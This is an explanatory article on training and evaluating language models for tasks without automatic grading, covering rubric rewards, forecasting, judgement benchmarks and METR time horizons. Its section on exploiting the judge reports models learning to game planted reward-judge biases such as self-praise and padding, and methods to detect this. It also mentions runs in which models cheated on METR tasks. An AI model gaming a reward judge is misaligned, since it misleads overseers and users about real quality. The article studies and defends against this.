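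They used this version to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, the test of medical advice, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
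| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points, and basing the rubric on a reference answer added 4 more. In a separate experiment, using one generic rubric for every question worked less well because it did not cover what each question required. Training with rubrics on science questions also improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, so practice on open-ended questions can help with automatically graded ones.

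These results have the same weakness as Su's. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards in training and also graded the test, so the trained model may have partly learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

By 2026, rubrics had become a common way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, including creative writing, instruction following, health care and scientific assistance. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining automatic grading for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either method alone. Other researchers use rubrics in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

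Few leading companies publish reports as detailed as *GLM-5*, so it is less clear what they use. According to *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing, data companies such as Mercor and Surge pay experts to write rubrics in medicine, law and finance, then sell the rubrics to AI laboratories. This is an investor's second-hand account, and it doesn't show how much of any model's training uses rubrics.

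### When the model learns to exploit the judge

The main objection to all model judges is that training amplifies their biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many answers because it is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but bias doesn't, since it favours the same feature every time. If a judge scores confident answers slightly higher, every training step can make the model a little more confident, whether or not its answers become more accurate.

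Wang and colleagues studied this under controlled conditions by giving a judge known biases. They trained Qwen3-4B with rubrics and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478.

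The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with no bias added to the judge. Its score rose to only 44.4 when the judge favoured certain words, and to 43.2 when the judge favoured blessings. Training with a judge that favoured self-praise lowered the score to 36.1. The planted biases were probably cruder than an ordinary judge's, but an ordinary judge has several biases at once, and nobody knows in advance what they are.

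The model found a bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to appear in good answers anyway. This makes a bias towards length worrying, because complete answers are often long. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem without planting any bias. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in that study, a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less accurate and worse overall.

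The rubrics explain much of this. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact about blood volume in pregnancy. A model can meet more of these by writing more, and it can meet a safety criterion by adding a standard line about seeing a doctor. A stronger judge made fewer mistakes about which criteria a response met, but it couldn't penalise faults the rubric didn't cover.

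The obvious remedy is to add criteria for common faults, but these are hard to write well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed such criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models write these criteria poorly because the task requires predicting how another model will go wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair defects in rubrics before training begins.

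*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which should make any one criterion harder to exploit. It can't supply a criterion that was missing from the start. To check for exploitation, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same responses every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores keep rising and the other judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. This check would miss exploitation of any bias the two judges share, because both scores would rise.

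Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for the point where exploitation begins. Developers could stop training at that point, much as DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards for R1. Stopping early preserves the gains so far but limits how much the model can learn from that judge. RLVR on mathematics can usually continue longer because a correct number is harder to fake.

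### Waiting for the outcome

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 100,000 forecasting questions about past events, 10,000 of them real and the rest synthetic. The model read news articles from before the prediction date and estimated the probability that each event would happen.

Researchers measure such forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

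The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Unlike a pass-or-fail grade, this score gives no advantage to bluffing. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 100% scores a worse 0.30.

The best system combined seven trained models and scored 0.190 on recent questions, better than much larger frontier models of the time. In simulated betting on the prediction market Polymarket, it made $52, a 10% return. The profit was small and simulated, but it suggests that a model can learn something about judgement under uncertainty from outcomes.

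*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict events that haven't happened yet. It stores each prediction along with the steps that led to it, and calculates the reward once the result is known. The model cannot have already seen the answer, but training is slow. If updates ran one after another and each waited a week for results, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take 200 years. Developers can collect many predictions at once, but by the time the results are known, the model being trained may differ a good deal from the one that made the predictions.

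*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that luck also makes these rewards noisy. Rubrics that grade the quality of the research can give earlier feedback, but they again rely on an imperfect judge.

Some companies run experiments to get outcomes they can use as a reward. Wing describes one, Periodic Labs, which uses robotic laboratories to look for new materials. A physical test is more reliable than a judge's opinion but slower and more expensive. It also suits materials better than strategy, because a laboratory can test two compounds side by side.

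### Questions without an agreed answer

Model verifiers, VeriFree and JEPO all need a reference answer, so they don't extend to questions on which experts disagree. A developer could write a reference answer to a disputed question in ethics or AI policy, but training would then reward the model for agreeing with whoever wrote it. Rubrics are more flexible because experts who disagree about the conclusion may still agree that a good answer should address the strongest objection and get the facts right. The HealthBench results suggest that rubrics are somewhat less effective without a reference answer, though most medical questions are less contested than those in ethics or AI policy.

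Another option is to train a judge on expert ratings, as Redwood's researchers did for critiques of arguments. This removes the need for a reference answer, but the experts' ratings must be worth imitating.

SpyRL is a training method that needs neither a reference answer nor an outside judge. 机器之心's *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes it as a game in which several copies of a model write a summary or story from the same material, except that one copy, the spy, gets a version with important parts missing. The copies then read each other's work and vote on which one is the spy. The program that chose the spy can check the votes, and writers who attract less suspicion earn more reward.

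In a blind test, ten doctoral students compared stories by trained and untrained models. Overall, they preferred the trained model's stories in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on another. The untrained model was a base model, so part of this gain may come from learning to write a complete response. The game also rewards only qualities that help reveal or hide missing information. It could teach a model to write a memo that uses all the relevant facts about the German market, but a well-informed memo with bad advice might attract no suspicion.

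## Are frontier models improving at judgement as fast as at mathematics?

AI models are getting better at judgement, but probably more slowly than at mathematics, and the pace depends heavily on the kind of judgement. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, models went from failing almost every problem on one very hard mathematics test to solving almost all of them. Their ratings of philosophical arguments moved steadily closer to those of experts, and they became much more efficient at designing experiments. But most did no better than guessing when choosing the better of two research proposals.

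Like other results from finished models, these show how fast models improve, but not how much of the improvement is transfer.

### The mathematics yardstick

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult maths problems with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page rounds this score to 98%. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models.

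That is a gain of about 93 points in 14 months, or 6.6 points a month. The gain was this fast partly because the test's problems are all very hard, so a model that reaches the necessary level can start solving many of them at about the same time. Tests of judgement often use other scales, and on some of them even a perfect model couldn't score 100, because the experts who supply the answers are inconsistent. Points per month therefore give only a rough comparison, so it also helps to consider how far models are from experts and when they might catch up.

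### Rating arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, tested models on questions with little empirical evidence and no practical way to verify an answer, where people have to rely on argument. The index, from Redwood Research and Anthropic, combines three tests:

| | LMCA | ACCoRD | DTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | rates arguments against a position | gives probabilities or preferences on related questions | answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory |
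| Items in the index | 1,461 arguments | 567 consistency rules | 407 questions |
| What earns a high score | agreement with expert ratings | answers that don't contradict each other | correct answers |
| Weight | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Estimated ceiling | about 85 | 100 | about 100 |

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) has 560 short texts that each defend a position in a subject such as philosophy or AI risk, along with arguments against them. Experts who disagree about the position may still agree that a particular objection to it is weak, so nobody has to settle the original question. The experts rate each argument on seven dimensions, including strength and correctness. The model's score depends only on the "overall" rating. According to Epoch AI, it is 100 times the Pearson correlation r between the model's ratings and the experts' average ratings:

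r = Σ(m − m̄)(h − h̄) ÷ √(Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(h − h̄)²)

Here m is the model's rating of an argument, h is the experts' rating, and m̄ and h̄ are the averages over the arguments. A correlation measures whether the ratings rise and fall together, but not whether they are at the same level. Suppose experts rate four arguments 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the model rated the worst argument 0.5 and the experts rated it 0.1. A model that rates every argument too highly can therefore score well on LMCA, and someone using it to filter out bad arguments would need to adjust for that.

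The ratings also come largely from one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. People agreed with each other more than they agreed with models, so the ratings don't just reflect one researcher's taste, but a larger and more varied group might have rated some arguments differently.

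ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. If a model gives a 30% chance that governments will sign a treaty on AI, it would be inconsistent to give a 40% chance that they will sign and enforce one. A model can pass without being right, for example by answering 50% to both questions.

DTBench covers situations in which one agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do, such as a game between two copies of the same model. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked every answer. Another 130 questions, which don't count towards the score, cover attitudes on which decision theorists disagree.

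In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, with a margin of error of 2.1. The estimated ceiling follows from the weights:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of slowing down.

Models have progressed much further on DTBench than on the other parts of the index. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Epoch AI notes that random guessing gives 40%, so on a scale where guessing counts as zero, Fable 5 scored (98 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or about 97 out of 100. If Opus 5 did about as well, DTBench accounts for less than one of the 17.4 points between Opus 5 and the ceiling, and almost all of the remaining room for improvement is in rating arguments and being consistent.

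This looks like a good example of verifier's law. Decision theory is about as abstract as the subjects in LMCA, and some of the same researchers built both tests, but models have nearly solved DTBench, which has an answer key. ACCoRD fits the law less well, because a program can check whether two probabilities are consistent as easily as it can check a multiple-choice answer, and the best models are still well below the ceiling. DTBench may be easier. Developers may also have trained models on far more multiple-choice questions than consistency checks.

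### When would models match the experts?

Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated in August 2026 that LMCA would "start saturating" in about a year. In December, Todd extended the trend since 2023 and projected that models would match human experts in the first half of 2028. He also reports similar progress on another Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment.

The two dates are less than a year apart, and both could be right. A test starts to saturate before models reach its ceiling, when the best scores get close to it and further gains become smaller. The researchers may also have extended different parts of the trend. Cooper and colleagues describe a linear rise since late 2024, while Todd's trend starts earlier. If progress was slower in the first year, including that year would give a later date.

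Parity also depends on whether the model has to match a perfect judge or a second human expert. A perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA because the ratings contain noise. If a second expert's ratings were equally noisy, the two sets of ratings would have a correlation of about 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. A model could therefore score 13 points below the ceiling and still agree with the ratings as well as another expert does.

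If the best score on the whole index reached the ceiling in spring 2028, about 20 months after Opus 5's result, it would have risen by just under one point a month, compared with 6.6 points a month for FrontierMath scores. This comparison is rough, because the scales are too different to conclude that judgement is improving a seventh as fast as mathematics, and the estimate assumes that ACCoRD keeps pace with LMCA. But the distortion would have to be large for judgement to be improving faster than mathematics.

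A model that reached parity on LMCA would be as good as an expert at rating other people's arguments, which is easier than thinking of good ones. Cooper and colleagues can also test how well a model thinks of arguments, by having it write a new objection to a position. Another model then rates the objection after seeing the rubric and several expert-rated objections. These scores don't yet count towards the index.

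### Choosing between research proposals

Research taste includes knowing which projects are worth doing, and models show little sign of improving at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another expert.

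Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions that might motivate a project, such as why a defence that does well on tests fails against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

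This filtering was necessary because, before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test can't show which researcher was right. It measures whether models agree with experienced researchers on the clearest cases.

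Fable 5's lead over chance is small. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would have been more than a one-in-three chance of the best score reaching 60%. The effect of longer reasoning is better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time. It was the only model to improve with effort in both versions of the test.

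Some of the failures occur because models often focus on how well a proposal answers the original question, although the instructions tell them not to. They do this especially when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Removing the original question improved models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Models may therefore have better research taste than their overall scores suggest, although 18 pairs is a very small sample.

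Newer models haven't done better on TASTE. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*) and found two newer models near chance and one below it. OpenAI's previous flagship, by contrast, had already scored 97.6% on FrontierMath. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, mostly of everyday use, but reading too much into the instructions would hurt a model on TASTE too.

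*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write over 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to those in the papers but were much worse at matching the specific approaches. A good idea that nobody published would score badly on this test, so originality may explain part of the gap. Still, a model with an expert's sense of which methods are promising should match more of the published approaches.

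### Designing experiments

Models are improving much faster at another part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, and asked them to design experiments. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran each experiment and reported the results, so that a model couldn't do well just by being a good programmer. Each attempt could use one H100, a chip for training AI, for up to 40 hours.

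Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. The best human attempt at each problem sets the standard for the main measure:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score

A model has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a score that an expert needs 40 hours to reach. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for human attempts.

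The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that, which is a 16-fold increase per year. But the quality of the final solutions, measured against the naive starting solution and the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months, an increase of about 80% per year, and didn't clearly accelerate.

Both trends can be true because progress on these problems slows as an attempt goes on. Suppose an expert gets 90% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and spends the next 30 on the last 10%. A model whose first idea is slightly better might match the expert's final score within a few hours. Its multiplier would be around 10, although its final solution might be only slightly better than the expert's. The multiplier is useful for someone short of computing power, but the trend in final scores is a better measure of how much the solutions have improved.

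TasteVal tests judgement, but it is graded automatically. A program scores each solution, usually in under 10 minutes, and the researchers chose problems that were easy to verify. A company could train models on similar problems with RLVR. So the rapid progress on TasteVal doesn't show that models are improving quickly at judgement on tasks that can't be graded automatically.

One of the experiments comes closer to that question. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. The table gives the compute multipliers of an older and a newer Anthropic model:

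| | Scoring method shown | Scoring method hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Newer model ÷ older model | 8.0 | 9.5 |

Hiding the scoring method from the models cut both multipliers by at least half, but the newer model was still eight to ten times as efficient as the older one. On this evidence, models are worse at the less verifiable version of the task but are improving at it just as quickly. The sample is small, the margins of error are wide, and a program still scored the final solutions. The human experts always knew the scoring method, so the lower multipliers probably understate how well the models would compare with people who didn't know it either.

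Other results suggest that some aspects of experimental judgement are weaker or slower to improve. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, models would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

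TasteVal also gives the model its problem and usually its measure of success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models before release, found in June that Claude Mythos 5 could solve hard software tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. In November, METR described Claude Mythos 5.2 as "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

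### Creative writing

Readers' preferences suggest that models are becoming better writers. On Text Arena, people vote for whichever of two responses to the same request they prefer, without knowing which models wrote them. Todd reports that the best creative-writing ratings there have risen steadily, apart from a drop with Claude Opus 4.8. The same model nearly matched the human experts on TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84, so the drop is a small sign that writing doesn't always improve along with other abilities.

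It is hard to compare this progress with progress in mathematics. Rankings like these usually convert votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The scale has no maximum and doesn't show where a good human writer would score, so a steady rise means only that readers keep preferring newer models to older ones.

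According to Todd, readers who took a *New York Times* quiz in 2026 preferred AI-generated text to writing by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. In the opinion of newspaper readers, models have apparently caught up with very good writers on passages of this kind. But the quiz didn't test whether a model could sustain a plot or a character over a whole novel, and critics might choose differently. Developers can also use RLHF to train models directly to win such votes.

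### Why rising scores don't show transfer

Todd suggests that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than the average skill, though probably still fast. Even where the improvement is clear, RLVR on mathematics and code may not be the cause.

Companies may be training models on these skills directly. Cooper and colleagues built their index partly because they want developers to improve models' conceptual reasoning, and they worked with Anthropic, whose model has the highest score. This doesn't mean that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on LMCA or anything like it, but outsiders would have no easy way to tell if it had. Such training wouldn't take much data, as Redwood's experiment with a few hundred expert ratings showed.

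Pre-training has also improved, which probably explains some of the early progress. Todd describes steady gains on LMCA over the past three years, a period that began most of a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Heavy use of RLVR came after the first of these gains, so transfer from it can't explain those early gains.

The timing of later gains fits transfer somewhat better. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of model capabilities, and finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The linear rise in conceptual reasoning covers almost the same period. RLVR could have caused both by teaching models to reason at length and check their work. But the gains could also come from the extra computing power that reasoning models use for each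 answer, or from continued improvements to the rest of their training.

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that progress on TasteVal may be a by-product of general improvement, because companies may not yet be training for experimental taste. If so, some of that progress could well be transfer, most likely from other graded work in AI development, such as making a training program run faster. Such work is much closer to TasteVal than competition mathematics is.

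The flat results on TASTE are easier to interpret than the rising scores elsewhere, which could come from transfer, direct training or better pre-training. Models became far better at mathematics between late 2025 and late 2026 without clearly improving at choosing between safety proposals, so none of these, including transfer, can have helped much with that skill. But TASTE has only 92 pairs, so it could easily miss an improvement of five points, and a bias towards answering the original question could hide a larger one.

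## Does success on automatically graded tasks predict success at real work?

Success on automatically graded tasks is a useful guide to real work, but it overstates how much models can finish on their own. Developers would reject much of the AI-written code that passes their projects' tests. The best models can complete test tasks that take a person about a week, but OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

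### How METR measures time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve has this form:

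chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the model should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

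By early 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months for six years. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

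The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) also found that a measured horizon can depend heavily on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated.

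Multiplying a model's time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

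METR's standard tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Testing one model takes about a thousand runs, so human grading would be expensive. The tasks also have to be self-contained, so that neither the model nor the people doing them need to know a company's history. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

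Many long jobs don't have clear goals, so the long tasks that get into a test suite are unusually easy to specify and grade. The November update added some long tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This result is pass-or-fail, so it can't show whether newer models' designs were closer to being useful.

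Horizons also differ between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that horizons for this kind of computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures but growing about as fast. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour horizon becomes three minutes.

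### When a model can check its own work

Some software tasks are even better suited to AI than METR's are. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the differences in spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering):

| Type of task | 50% horizon, compared with METR's tasks |
|---|---|
| Software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas | about 20 times longer |
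| Randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies | 2 to 3 times shorter |

Together, these estimates imply that a model's horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the first type of task than on the second. Greenblatt had expected the first ratio to be about 4, and now thinks a ratio well over 100 is plausible. He estimated that the horizon on easily checked tasks is between a month and several years, though models would reach 90% reliability only on much shorter tasks.

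Greenblatt based this partly on his own experiments. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, along with guidance he wrote in an hour or two. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program came close to beating a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. On an AI research task that depended more on finding good ideas, the agents made only about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. These are one researcher's estimates, and others can't repeat the tests because he didn't name the projects.

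When a kind of task is easy to check, developers can train a model on it, and the model can test its work as it goes. It can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat for days. A bad decision then usually delays the project instead of ruining it.

Retrying failed steps can greatly improve a model's chance of finishing a long job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If it can't detect its mistakes, it will complete the job in 0.99^100, or 37%, of attempts. If a test reveals every mistake and the model gets one more try at each failed step, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.01², or 99.99%, and its chance of completing the job to 99%. The length of job it can complete half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 6,900. Real gains would be smaller, because tests miss some mistakes and a model may make the same mistake twice.

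Greenblatt divides tasks into three groups on this basis:

1. The model can easily check its own work.
2. Developers can check the work in training, but the model can't easily check it while working.
3. The work is hard for anyone to check.

A forecasting question about a past event belongs in the second group, because the developers know the outcome but the model doesn't. Greenblatt's impression is that performance differs much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third.

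If he is right, a large gap between tests and real work doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed to transfer. RLVR can use tasks from the first two groups. If access to this training were the main advantage, models should do nearly as well on the second group as on the first, and much worse on the third. A large gap between the first and second groups, with a small one between the second and third, would suggest that much of the advantage comes from being able to test and retry. But nobody has measured these gaps, and direct training on hard-to-check tasks could also have narrowed the second one.

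### Code that passes the tests

The difference between a passing grade and usable work is especially clear in software, because people can review the same code that a program has graded. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready for the project to use.

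Four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests did not detect. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that passed, roughly a third of the time the original work took.

Writing working code for these tasks wasn't unusually difficult. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so with a β of 1 the formula above predicts a 43% success rate on a 1.3-hour task, close to the 38% that METR found. The model mostly fell short on the other work the tasks required. This may help explain why experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in an earlier METR trial.

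The sample was tiny, both projects had very high standards, and METR's staff did the reviewing. In March, METR (2026) ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 solutions written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution.

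Maintainers don't always agree about what is acceptable. METR therefore also gave them 47 human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI solutions accepted ÷ 0.68

This adjustment would raise a 34% acceptance rate to 50%. Even after it, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores.

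The evidence that acceptance rates are improving more slowly than test scores is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is far too uncertain to show a difference in pace. In one of the three projects, the gap seemed to be narrowing.

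Acceptance rates also understate progress. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many solutions that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, which is much easier for a developer to repair. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. All five models are now more than a year old.

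Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. This was uncommon in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions to 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found a valid solution for only one of the problems.

### Tests for fuzzy work

A better test would include more tasks whose goals or results are unclear. Grading these is expensive, but one proposal for software work is to have engineers grade an AI agent's attempts at tasks they have just done themselves. Before starting a task, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes down roughly what they want to achieve. After the engineer finishes, a model turns those notes into a full task description and a list of criteria, which the engineer checks. The agent then attempts the same task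 from the saved copy.

The engineer has just solved the same problem, so they should be able to judge the result quickly. The proposal assumes grading an attempt takes less than 5% of the time the engineer spent on the task. For a ten-hour task, that is less than half an hour per attempt, so grading 20 attempts would take less time than doing the task. If a model can apply the criteria reliably, later attempts need no human grading.

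The method won't cover the least clearly defined work, such as writing a strategy document. Engineers may also favour solutions that resemble their own. A partial remedy is to give agents a large project with a clear final goal that they can reach only by making many decisions about priorities that have no clear right answer.

Finer grading also helps, as it did when 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to reproduce a 2018 experiment on AI debate. In the original experiment, two AI debaters disagreed about which digit an image showed and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, which saw only six pixels in all. The researcher testing the models listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met.

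GPT-3 soon got lost. GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as placeholders. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to build a real search procedure for the debaters, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but contained subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three of GPT-5.6's.

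The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, long before most attempts succeeded. But this was a single task with a published method and a known result. Copying an experiment is much easier to specify than choosing one, so steady progress at copying experiments doesn't imply steady progress at choosing them.

### Office work and legal work

OpenAI built GDPval with help from hundreds of experts to test AI on realistic tasks from many occupations. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet AI's economic effects remained small. Epoch AI argues that this is because developers need tests they can run quickly and often, which limits them to clean tasks with a definite end, while real jobs are messier. That is plausible, but companies also take time to adopt new tools, so small economic effects alone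 don't show that the test is misleading.

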